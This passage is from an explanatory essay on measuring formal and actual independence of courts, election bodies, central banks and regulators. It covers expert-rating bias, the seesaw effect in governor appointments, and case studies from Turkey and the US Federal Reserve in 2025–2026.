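Comparisons between countries are harder because most experts rate only one. If all five experts on a country are strict, readers cannot tell this from the scores alone. V-Dem recruits some experts to rate a second country over a long period and others to rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, known as anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in the scores reflect differences in the experts' standards.

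Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that where few experts link a country to the rest of the data, there is little information to correct for strictness, so the model's estimates stay closer to the average of the raw scores. They add that experts tend to judge whole periods at once, and V-Dem's website lets them drag one score across many years. Counting each of those years as a separate judgement would make the experts seem far more reliable than they are, so V-Dem treats any stretch in which no expert changes a score as a single observation.

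The result is an estimate with a range of uncertainty. V-Dem's *Methodology* advises users to treat a difference between two scores as more than measurement error when their ranges do not overlap. The ranges will often overlap when the difference is small, whether the scores are for two countries' election commissions or for one commission in successive years.

### Thirteen measures of judicial independence

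If different measures of actual independence capture the same thing, they should rank countries in roughly the same order. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton tested this for courts using 13 existing measures. Three scored formal rules. The other ten were meant to capture practice and drew on sources such as expert surveys, a survey of business executives and the US State Department's annual human rights reports.

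Several measures of judicial independence had odd components. One used the share of a country's money held in forms other than cash, on the theory that people trust banks where courts enforce contracts. Another combined the impartiality of the legal system with public order, so Cuba could score fairly well. A third gave its top score only to countries with certain formal rules, including terms of at least seven years for senior judges. A country whose judges were free in practice but had weak legal protection could never get that score, which hides cases where actual independence exceeds formal independence.

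Even so, the ten measures of practice were all positively correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.75. Some of the highest correlations were between measures based on the same State Department reports, so they prove little. But one of those measures also had a correlation of 0.71 with the survey of business executives, a separate source.

The three measures of formal rules agreed much less, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.29. They covered different provisions, and countries with one kind of protection did not reliably have the others. Correlations between formal and actual measures ranged from −0.13 to 0.49, and two thirds were below 0.30. The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt had produced a formal measure and an actual measure from the same questionnaire, and the correlation between the two was just 0.20.

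Poor measurement of the rules may partly explain why formal independence is only weakly linked to judges' behaviour. If three indices give conflicting results about which countries have formal independence, none of them is likely to predict behaviour well, even if some rules do affect judges. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton recommend combining the measures of independence in practice in a statistical model, but studying legal rules one at a time.

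Ríos-Figueroa and Staton also found that measures of judicial independence agreed less in poorer countries. They compared one State Department measure with each of the others, and every correlation was weaker among countries below the median income. In that group, the correlation with Feld and Voigt's measure of independence in practice was negative. Data were also more likely to be missing for poor countries, so a researcher who checks a result against several measures will mostly be checking it in rich countries, where the measures agree more closely. When they re-ran a well-known study of courts and political rights with estimates for the missing countries, the effect of the study's own measure of judicial independence fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

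### Do ratings follow the political mood?

Agreement between experts is reassuring only if their errors are independent. If they all read the same alarming news and rate institutions a little more harshly, their scores will fall together and they will agree as much as before.

Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that something like this may have happened. Average democracy scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that also relies on experts, had declined modestly over the previous decade. They looked for the same decline in facts that need little judgement. The share of elections that ruling parties lost had shown no clear trend since about 2000. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms in 234 cases and made serious attempts to stay on in 60 of them, again with no clear trend. Governments were jailing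 more journalists, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

V-Dem's model corrects for harsh and lenient experts, but Little and Meng note that it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. Wider reporting on threats to democracy could have changed those standards. Little and Meng accept another explanation, that leaders have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, such as putting loyalists in charge of election commissions. But they argue that such methods should eventually affect election results. This argument is weaker for courts, audit offices and central banks, because a government may capture one of these without changing any election result.

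*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) gave the critics some support, although three of its four authors have also worked on V-Dem. Its scores, based on observable indicators, pointed to no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the suspected bias on V-Dem's own experts. Of the 334 who took part, 88 per cent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they knew best. To find out whether one view caused the other, the researchers randomly assigned about half the experts to answer questions about global democracy first, and the rest to answer questions about their own country first.

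The experts who had first been prompted to think about the world rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase). The others rated it at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same prompt did make experts significantly more negative about their country's restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep pessimism about the world from affecting their judgements on their own subject.

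The experiment rules out less than this suggests. The estimate of −0.04 is in the direction Little and Meng predicted, and the margin of error allows for an effect as large as −0.11. One survey question is also a weak stimulus for people who have read about democratic decline for years and mostly believe in it already.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with how the ratings they gave V-Dem had changed between 2012 and 2023. Opinions about their own country predicted these changes better than opinions about the world. In a simulation that replaced the largely pessimistic group with an equally optimistic one, the typical change in ratings went from −0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. They regard this difference as minor, and it is minor for any single rating. But these experts' real ratings changed by only −0.03 on average, so a bias of that size could account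 for the whole change. The comparison does not prove that it did, since experts may also judge the world by the country they know best.

The dispute therefore mainly concerns small changes in world averages. A gloomy mood that lowers every country's score by a similar amount will not change which countries' courts or election commissions are rated freest in a given year. Mood is also a poor explanation for large drops in one country, and Little and Meng themselves accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela. A slight worldwide fall in ratings of EMB autonomy would be much less convincing unless something countable supported it, such as a rise in dismissals of commissioners.

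### Subtracting one score from another

Subtracting a score for actual independence from a score for formal independence usually doesn't measure the gap between them, because the two scores rarely share a scale. Among the regulators that Hanretty and Koop studied, formal independence ranged from 0 to 0.99 with an average of 0.45, while actual independence ranged from −2.03 to 1.88 with an average of 1.

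The answer depends on how a researcher converts the scores. The table covers an agency that is exactly average on both scales and the invented agency with five heads, whose formal independence is assumed to be 0.80. A positive figure means the agency appears freer in practice than on paper.

| Actual minus formal independence | Average agency | Invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.55 | −1.51 |
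| Both scales stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.32 | −0.47 |
| Standard deviations from the average | 0.00 | −3.68 |

All three methods show the invented agency as less free than its statute provides, but they give different results for the average agency. When the scales are stretched to run from 0 to 1, the average agency appears much freer in practice than on paper, but only because a few agencies with very low scores set the bottom of the scale for actual independence. With standard deviations, the average agency's gap is always zero, because the method sets both averages to zero. Standard deviations can therefore show that one agency falls further short of its statute than another, but not whether agencies in general are freer or less free than the law provides.

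Researchers can safely subtract actual independence from formal independence when both are measured in the same unit. Feld and Voigt, for example, compared the average time judges actually served with the term the law prescribed. If the law sets a nine-year term and judges serve five years on average, the gap is four years. For broader scores, researchers can test whether institutions with more formal independence also tend to have more actual independence, which doesn't require a common scale.

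## Central banks: legal reform followed by political appointments

In 1992, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published an index of central banks' legal independence and compared both the legal scores and the turnover of governors with inflation. In industrial countries, central banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal scores had no such relationship with inflation, but prices rose faster where governors changed more often. A central bank's statute therefore seemed a reasonable guide to its behaviour in industrial countries but a poor one in developing countries. The direction of cause in the turnover result is unclear, since governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is high.

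Over the following decades, most countries gave their central banks much stronger legal protection. If governments had accepted the purpose of these laws, they should also have started choosing governors with fewer political ties.

### The seesaw effect

A law can remove one means of controlling a central bank without changing a government's reasons for wanting control. Suppose a finance minister orders interest rate cuts before each election until a new law bans such orders. The minister still wants a strong economy on polling day, and could appoint a governor who will cut rates without being told to, or raise public spending, which also stimulates the economy.

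The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson named this the seesaw effect in 2008. When a reform closes one channel of control but the balance of political power stays much the same, politicians use another to get what they wanted before.

Governments can use appointments to keep influence over a central bank after a reform has made it legally independent. Even where the law bans ministers from giving the bank instructions, the executive in most countries has a large say in choosing the governor. That choice matters more after a reform, because a minister who can no longer overrule the governor or easily dismiss them may have to live with the governor's views for years.

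### Measuring political appointments

*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect in 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between January 1985 and January 2020. Because loyalty can't be observed directly, the paper uses biographies, press reports and economists' opinions to judge whether each new governor was likely to be more loyal to the government than to the bank's mandate.

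They used the biographies to record whether each governor had come straight from a job in the executive, shared the ruling party's politics or had a relative in the party. Yannis Stournaras became governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014, shortly after serving as finance minister. When Miguel Ángel Fernández Ordóñez became governor of the Bank of Spain in 2006, his wife sat in Madrid's regional assembly for the Socialists, who governed nationally. Shared politics was the most common tie, at 45 per cent of appointments, followed by a job in the executive at 27 per cent and family at 3 per cent.

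The researchers searched major English-language newspapers for articles published within three months of each appointment and noted whether any described it as politically motivated. Foreign newspapers pay less attention to small countries, but they tend to report disputes. The appointment of a Czech governor normally produces a handful of articles, whereas the researchers found more than 160 for Zdeněk Tůma, whom President Václav Havel appointed in 2000, ignoring the government's recommendations.

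They also emailed 587 academic economists in February 2020, leaving out anyone with a central bank contract, and received 262 replies. They asked whether each governor of the respondent's own central bank had been politically independent when appointed. For each governor, they subtracted the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". They counted a governor as independent if the score was above zero.

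| Evidence | What counted as independent | Share of governors |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | No job, party or family tie to the executive | about 44% |
| Press | No report of political motives | 62.5% |
| Economists | More "yes" than "no" answers | 61.2% |
| All three together | No sign of political influence in any of them | 31.9% |

A governor scores 1 or 0 on each kind of evidence, and the index is the average of the three. A governor who came straight from the finance ministry but whom the newspapers and most economists regarded as independent would score 0.67. The mean score was 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

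The three kinds of evidence agree only moderately, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.42. But the index does predict early departure, which is one of the usual signs of political interference. A governor who scored one standard deviation higher was about 32 per cent less likely to leave early. The economists are the weakest source, because in 2020 they were recalling appointments from as far back as 1985 and already knew how each governor had turned out. The press reports date from the time of the appointment, so they do not have this problem.

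### After the reforms

Legal independence rose sharply after 1997, but the average score for governors hardly changed. It slipped a little until 2013 and then rose moderately for a time. Ioannidou and colleagues compared appointments within the same country under weaker and stronger laws, using Romelli's legal index. Moving from the lowest possible legal score to the highest was associated with a rise of only 0.06 in the governor's score, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

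The overall legal index also covers matters such as lending, so the researchers repeated the test using only the rules on the appointment, tenure and dismissal of governors and boards. These rules are meant to keep politics out of the governor's post, but the result was still close to zero, at 0.05. They also found no link when they used each kind of evidence separately, or when they left out the euro area, where national central banks no longer set interest rates alone. They found none in richer or poorer countries either. The 1992 study's contrast between rich and poor countries concerned inflation and does not carry over to the choice of governors.

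Economic trouble might lead a government both to strengthen its central bank law and to appoint a political ally as governor. The appointment could then hide a real benefit of the law. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects the law but should have no other connection with the appointment. They chose the average legal independence of the other central banks in the region in the same year, because countries often copy their neighbours' reforms. They then used only the part of each country's legal score that this average predicted, and again found no link with the choice of governor.

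This test would fail if a shock to the whole region, such as a debt crisis, led several governments both to rewrite their laws and to change the kind of governor they appoint. Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and interpret the result cautiously.

They found a different pattern once a central bank gained the power to set monetary policy itself, as the Bank of England did in the late 1990s. Before that, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with slightly more independent appointments, though the link was not statistically significant. Afterwards, it was associated with appointments that were significantly more political. An extra 0.1 on the legal score for protecting governors was associated with a result on the governor index about 0.19 lower than it would have been before the reform, a difference of half a standard deviation.

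This fits the seesaw effect, but the evidence for it is less solid than the finding of no overall link. Because countries tend to change many parts of a central bank law together, the researchers cannot tell which reform, if any, prompted governments to appoint allies. They got similar results when they used the dates of reforms to lending limits, transparency or the bank's own finances, with the strongest result for finances. The data also cover fewer than six appointments per country on average over 35 years, spread across the periods before and after reform, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The paper's abstract describes appointments as increasingly political, which is a strong claim given how stable the average score was.

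The negative pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the IMF, both of which give outsiders some leverage over the government. Populist governments were less likely to appoint independent governors, although in the strictest comparison this was statistically significant only for right-wing populists. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, links populism to weaker central bank laws but not to more dismissals of governors. The two studies are compatible, because a government that waits for a vacancy and fills it with an ally doesn't need to dismiss anyone, and this would not show up in the turnover rate.

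Ioannidou and colleagues also subtracted each country's average governor score from its legal score. Independence in law exceeded independence in practice by the most in Bolivia and Venezuela, and fell furthest below it in the United Kingdom and Australia. The average difference across all countries was 0.10, but the two indices use different scales, so the ranking is more informative than the figure.

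### Inflation, debt and the bond market

Political appointments matter largely because the appointees tend to behave differently from other governors once in office. Ioannidou and colleagues asked the same economists whether each governor had, with hindsight, acted independently. The economists usually said yes for governors who had looked independent when appointed. The researchers found the same link when they used only biographies or only press reports, so it does not come merely from asking the same people twice.

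Inflation was also about 0.46 percentage points lower under a governor who scored one standard deviation higher on independence. The risk of a sovereign debt crisis during the governor's time in office was 4.1 percentage points lower, a big difference since such crises occurred in only about 5.5 per cent of the sample. The legal index had no significant relationship with inflation after controlling for other features of the country and the governor.

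They found no similar link with banking or currency crises, which suggests that government borrowing is the connection. A friendly governor may help ministers finance their debts for longer than is wise, or ministers may look for a friendly governor when they already expect trouble paying.

On the second account, political appointments are a symptom of economic trouble. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that their findings do not necessarily mean that political appointees cause inflation or debt crises, because governments may make more political appointments when prices are already rising or budgets are under strain. The link with inflation remained after they controlled for the inflation each governor inherited. This does not rule out the second account, because a finance ministry can see a crisis coming before it appears in the figures.

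Financial markets offer a cleaner test because bond prices can react within days of the announcement of a new governor, before the governor has done anything. The study covered an 11-day period around each announcement and excluded cases in which the previous governor had left early, since early departures often happen in a crisis. Returns on two-year government bonds were 0.12 per cent higher when the new governor scored one standard deviation higher on independence. Currencies also tended to strengthen, but just short of statistical significance. These movements are small, and they reflect what investors expected rather than what the governors later did.

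*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) studied 132 changes of governor and found that political ones led to a temporary trade-off between growth and inflation. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the political appointee also held unorthodox views on monetary policy. Ties to the government therefore seem to damage a central bank's credibility less when the governor's economic views are conventional.

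### Pressure on a sitting governor

A government can also keep a governor in office and try to influence their decisions. In 1971 President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to lower interest rates ahead of the next year's election. An earlier version of *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2023) describes the pressure as successful and the low rates as one cause of the high inflation that followed. Burns stayed in his post until 1978, so his tenure alone would suggest that he was secure and independent.

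This kind of pressure usually falls on the head of the central bank. The economist Thomas Drechsel found that 92 per cent of US presidents' meetings with Federal Reserve officials were with the chairman. Presidents and central bankers have good reasons to discuss the economy, so a meeting is not necessarily an attempt at influence. But a president who wanted to influence the bank would have the best opportunity with the chairman.

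Political pressure is also fairly common. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* summarises research by Carola Binder, who examined 118 central banks and found about 10 per cent of them under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only pressure that somebody noticed and reported. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, a survey of recent research, Eijffinger and de Haan conclude that pressure often changes policy.

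Stournaras, the Greek finance minister who became governor, later came under pressure himself. After a rival party took power in 2015, prosecutors brought a case against his wife, which many people saw as a way to make him resign. A court acquitted her several years later. A governor's ties to the government that appointed him can become a liability under the next one. An index based on the day of appointment misses this change, so it will count some governors as political even though they spend most of their term facing a hostile government.

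### Turkey, 2019 to 2021

Turkey's central bank was formally independent when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan began to replace its governors. Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya and replaced him with Murat Uysal, who served for 16 months.

Naci Ağbal, who followed in November 2020, raised the bank's main interest rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent, although he had been finance minister under Erdoğan and looked like a political appointee. Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase and less than five months after appointing him. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for the ruling party. He began cutting rates that September, and by the autumn of 2022 official inflation had passed 80 per cent. High energy prices contributed, but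 few other countries facing them had inflation nearly as high.

Ağbal's case shows that a president cannot be sure how an ally will behave once in office. The power to appoint therefore gives a president much more control when combined with the power to dismiss. In practice, the law did not stop Erdoğan from dismissing governors.

Measures of actual independence differ in how well they capture these events. Uysal and Ağbal served an average of about ten months, a turnover rate of about 1.2 a year, which is roughly six times the average for European regulators. The political vulnerability measure would not capture the dismissals, because Erdoğan was president throughout and there was no national election between the first dismissal and the third.

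### The US Federal Reserve, 2025 to 2026

Replacing one person does less to change policy at the Federal Reserve, because a committee of 12 sets interest rates. Its members are the Fed's seven governors and five heads of its regional banks. The governors have staggered 14-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only "for cause". But every vacancy among the governors gives the president a chance to move the committee closer to his own views.

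President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour Trump called on her to resign, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had fired a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies the accusation. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026.

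Cook sued, and a federal court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to suspend that order. The majority rejected the government's arguments that courts could not review the president's reasons for a removal and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was sufficient cause. It held that "cause" must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

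Cook had argued that only a short list of failings, such as neglect of duty, could justify removal, and that private conduct before she took office could never count. The majority found this too strict, but did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met the threshold for removal. It ruled for Cook on the narrower ground that Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A footnote allowed him to try again to remove her with a fairer procedure.

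On the same day, the Court removed this kind of protection from most other independent agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that Congress could not shield the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent. The majority in Cook's case treated the Fed as an exception because of the country's long history of independent central banks. The Fed's protection therefore depends on both the statute and how the Court reads that history.

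Trump acted on the invitation in the footnote. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 he set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two people he had chosen for other posts. On 6 November, the two sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

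ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes a letter of 17 November in which Cook's lawyer called the committee "a façade" for a decision already made. The White House had warned that the committee might draw conclusions against her if she did not attend. In early December Cook was still a governor, and the hearing was scheduled for 14 December.

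The Fed also got a new chair in May 2026, when Jerome Powell's term as chair ended and Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee, succeeded him. Earlier that year, the Justice Department had tried to investigate Powell over his brief testimony about the renovation of the Fed's buildings. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the case was later dropped. Schnabel (2026) recalls in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that Powell spoke of "legal attacks" on the Fed at his last press conference as chair.

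Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, predicted in 2024 that Trump would replace Powell if he returned to office. Blinder noted that this would be legal, but worried about who would come next. Trump's attempt to remove Cook has kept the government in court for more than a year, whereas to choose a new chair he needed only the end of Powell's term and the Senate's consent. This contrast fits the seesaw effect, because removal was difficult while appointment remained open to the president. But Warsh has only one of the 12 votes, and his nomination alone does not show that he will defer to the president.

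### Whether the law still matters

Defenders of legal protection can still argue that the law makes interference harder. A president who has to find a cause, hold a hearing and win in court may decide not to bother, or may fail. Cook's case supports this argument. Fifteen months after Trump said he had fired her, she was still voting on interest rates, whereas Ağbal lost his job overnight. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the statute, however, because Cook also had courts willing to rule against the president, and the administration went back to devise a new procedure instead of ignoring the courts.

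The seesaw effect is also evidence that laws matter. If central bank statutes had no influence, a government could go on giving orders after a reform and would gain nothing by changing the kind of person it appointed. If appointments did become more political once central banks controlled policy, this suggests that ministers took the loss of their old powers seriously.

Eijffinger and de Haan, quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, call legal independence "necessary but not sufficient" for actual independence. Turkey's experience makes it hard to dispute that legal independence is insufficient, but calling it necessary is too strong. Australia's government has the legal power to overrule the Reserve Bank, yet the country's governors appear to be among the most independent in practice relative to their legal independence. A strong statute may be necessary only where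 politicians have no settled habit of restraint.

The evidence on inflation is also divided. Eijffinger and de Haan report that recent studies of changes in the law find a negative link between independence and inflation. Alexander Jung of the European Central Bank studied 155 central banks over 50 years and found that those shielded from government control kept prices more stable (reprinted in SUFE's *Why central bank independence matters*, 2025). But in the 2023 version of their paper, Ioannidou and colleagues re-examined a famous 1993 comparison that had linked legal independence to low inflation. They reproduced the result for the original countries and years, but the correlation fell close to zero when they added later years.

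These results may differ because some studies follow one country through a reform while others compare many countries at once. Neither approach shows whether the law itself lowers inflation, because a public that dislikes inflation may demand both a stronger law and lower inflation. Even if the law helps keep inflation down, it may do so by limiting lending to the government or setting a clear inflation target, without making the governor any less political.

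The argument about cost also leaves out the effect of threats that nobody carries out. The Supreme Court majority made this point when it rejected a weak definition of "cause". If any alleged misstep could justify removal, each governor would have that in mind when voting. A governor who votes for lower rates to avoid an investigation has lost some actual independence, although the president has broken no law and the governor keeps the job. The target also bears legal costs, and Cook's colleagues have watched her defend herself for more than a year.

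Otmar Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, warned in 2013 that a central bank facing strong political opposition might give up its independence in practice to preserve it on paper. Politicians would then have no reason to attack the statute, and the bank's score for legal independence would stay high. Issing thought this bargain would undermine the basis of the bank's independence.

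Legal rules that bind a central bank's decisions seem to limit the damage a political governor can do. In the 2025 study, inflation was generally lower under more independent governors, but this difference disappeared at banks with an explicit inflation target. It was smaller, but still present, in the euro area, where each governor has one vote among many. Countries that adopt inflation targets may be more careful about inflation anyway, so the target may not explain the whole effect. But outsiders can check a governor's performance against a published target, whatever the reasons for the appointment.

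## Regulatory agencies: the effect of statutes, courts and coalition politics

Stronger central bank laws did not lead governments to appoint governors who were less political. Researchers can examine the effect of statutes more closely in regulatory agencies, because one country may have half a dozen, each with its own statute but all facing the same politicians and courts. Most of the research covers Western Europe.

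### Neither necessary nor sufficient

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared formal and actual independence at 16 West European regulators. It used fuzzy-set analysis, a method suited to small numbers of cases. Each agency gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a category, such as formally independent agencies or agencies independent in practice. Formal independence would count as sufficient for independence in practice if agencies almost never scored lower in practice than on paper, and as necessary if they almost never scored higher.

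Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, for example, appears freer in practice than on paper, which suggests that an agency can be independent without a strong statute. Sweden's financial regulator appears less free than its statute provides, so a strong statute does not seem to be enough.

Maggetti found that other conditions were decisive: the agency's age, its membership of European regulatory networks, and the number of veto players in the country (actors who must agree before a policy or law can change). Age may matter because an agency needs time to earn a reputation that deters interference. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that some early twentieth-century US agencies won their independence by building a good reputation and a broad range of supporters. A European network could help in a similar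 way by giving a regulator allies whom its own minister does not control.

Maggetti found that regulators were more independent of politicians in economies with close ties between business and government, although he had expected them to be less independent. He reasoned that an agency cannot serve both industry and politicians, so a regulator that depends on industry may find it easier to resist ministers. Hanretty and Koop later found no such link in their overall measure of actual independence.

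A strong statute can still make actual independence more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never get it and some people who get it have never smoked. To find out whether a strong statute has this effect, and how large it is, researchers need to study more than 16 agencies.

### A comparison of 87 agencies

Hanretty and Koop compared 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. They used their own latent trait scores for formal independence, and measured actual independence by how long agency heads stayed in office and how often they were replaced soon after a change of government. They then used a multilevel regression to estimate how actual independence varied with each factor, holding the others constant. This model gave each country its own baseline, because regulators in the same country share politicians, courts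 and traditions.

Besides formal independence, Hanretty and Koop were most interested in the rule of law and veto players. They expected politicians who respect court rulings to show similar respect to regulators, which often act rather like courts when they decide cases and impose penalties. They measured the rule of law with a World Bank index that combines 77 indicators from 31 sources.

Veto players should protect a regulator because a minister who wants to punish it may need the consent of coalition partners or parliament. In Norway, the head of the financial regulator, Svein Aasmundstad, left in May 1992 after a dispute with the agency's board and the finance ministry. The government appointed his successor only after parliament had reaffirmed the agency's independence.

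Across the 87 agencies, the correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, practically zero. Yet in the full regression, formal independence had a positive coefficient of 1.118, significant at the 1 per cent level.

These results are compatible because the correlation compares all the agencies, whatever their countries are like, while the regression compares agencies in similar conditions. The table uses four invented agencies to show how the results can both hold, applying Hanretty and Koop's coefficients for formal independence and the rule of law and setting the first agency's actual independence at 1.00.

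| Agency | Country's rule of law | Formal independence | Predicted actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.22 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.11 |

Within each country, the agency with the stronger statute is 0.22 units more independent in practice. But the country with stronger statutes also has a weaker rule of law, which lowers the actual independence of both its agencies by 0.56 units. Across all four agencies, the correlation between statutory strength and actual independence is therefore zero, even though a stronger statute makes each agency more independent.

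The real data can show this pattern only if formal independence tends to be higher where other conditions are less favourable. Gilardi found that agencies did get more formal independence in countries with fewer veto players. A government that can change policy without anyone else's consent has more trouble convincing investors that it will keep its promises, so it has more to gain from a strong statute.

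The positive result therefore depends on the choice of controls. It held when Hanretty and Koop used Gilardi's scores for formal independence, a different measure of the rule of law, or only the years from 1990 to 2010. But it lost significance when they extended the six-month limit for new heads, which is a weakness because the theory gives no reason to set the limit at six months.

### How much difference a statute makes

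The coefficients are hard to compare directly because the factors have different scales. Multiplying each coefficient by its factor's standard deviation, a measure of how much the factor typically varies, makes them comparable.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Change in actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.118 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rule of law | 1.400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
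| Veto players | 0.171 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

Actual independence has a standard deviation of 0.82, so the effect of formal independence is modest. The effect of the rule of law is more than twice as large. One standard deviation on the rule-of-law index is about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. The effects of formal independence and veto players are too close to rank. In Hanretty and Koop's simpler model, which leaves out population, wealth and two other controls, the same calculation gives 0.23 for formal independence and 0.28 for veto players.

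On average, 9 per cent of changes of government were followed by a new agency head within six months. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence lowers that figure by about 4.4 percentage points, as does one additional veto player. The number of veto players had no clear link with how long heads stayed in office overall, perhaps because coalition partners can block a political dismissal but cannot stop a head from retiring or taking a better job.

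A strong statute alone cannot close the largest gaps in actual independence between agencies. In 2004, Greece's new government replaced the whole board of the country's financial markets regulator, which scored almost 2.25 units below Germany's BaFin on actual independence. Moving from the lowest formal independence in the sample to the highest would add only 1.1 units. Hanretty and Koop calculate that for the Greek regulator to overtake BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest level of formal independence in the sample.

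They are still optimistic about reform, because a parliament can amend a statute but has no simple way to strengthen the rule of law. But they compare different agencies and do not observe what happens to an agency when its statute changes. A government that already meant to leave its regulator alone may have been more willing to give it strong legal protection. In that case the statute would partly reflect the government's restraint instead of causing it.

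Hanretty and Koop also failed to confirm one of Maggetti's conditions, since older agencies were no more independent than younger ones. They found more independence in larger countries, which fits the idea that politicians and regulators in small states know each other too well, but they warn that this result may be an artefact of fitting too many factors to too few countries.

### Party ties among regulators

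An agency head who survives a change of government may still owe the job to a party. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He searched annual reports, press archives and biographies for links between each appointee and a governing party. He counted appointees as linked if they were former ministers or members of parliament, election candidates, political aides or ordinary members of the party.

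Strong statutes might keep party allies out of agencies by taking appointments away from individual ministers, or by signalling that interference is improper. But they might also encourage political appointments through the seesaw effect, as central bank laws may have done.

The second prediction fits the data better. Among the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least legal independence, 14 per cent had ties to a governing party. The share was 20 to 22 per cent in the middle three fifths and 35 per cent in the top fifth. After allowing for the size and age of the agency, the rule of law and other differences, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the probability of appointing someone with such ties rose from 3 per cent at the least independent agencies to 26 per cent at the most independent. The odds were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts, as one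 would expect if governments put their allies in the most influential posts.

The finding is more striking because his measure of legal independence covers only the rules on agency heads and boards, including who appoints them, how long they serve and whether the government can dismiss them. These rules should do the most to keep political parties out of the agencies.

Half of the Austrian appointees and 41 per cent of the French ones had ties to a governing party, compared with none in Denmark or Finland. Countries where parties routinely fill public posts might need strong statutes to reassure investors, so this practice could explain both the statutes and the appointments. Ennser-Jedenastik reduced this possible confounding by comparing agencies within the same country, and the link between formal independence and party appointments remained. He nevertheless warns that data of this kind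 can hardly ever prove cause and effect. Highly independent agencies might, for example, offer more attractive jobs with which to reward party members.

Veto players had no clear effect on party ties. Coalition partners who could block each other's candidates may prefer to share out the posts.

Ennser-Jedenastik's findings and those of Hanretty and Koop can both be right, because the studies measure different things. A strong statute makes it harder for a new government to remove the agency head it inherits, which gives the outgoing government a reason to appoint an ally before it leaves. In an earlier study, Ennser-Jedenastik found that high legal independence protected agency executives with ties to opposition parties, while executives at weakly protected agencies tended to lose their jobs over such ties. An agency can therefore look independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure because the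 last government's ally is still running it. That ally may well resist the current government but may have been much more obliging to the previous one.

Party ties are also weaker evidence of political control than interference is. A former minister may resist political pressure as a regulator, and Ennser-Jedenastik did not test whether appointees with party ties made different decisions. He also sees a possible benefit in such appointments, since voters elect parties to carry out policies and a government with allies in the agencies can keep more of its promises.

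### Rewriting the statute

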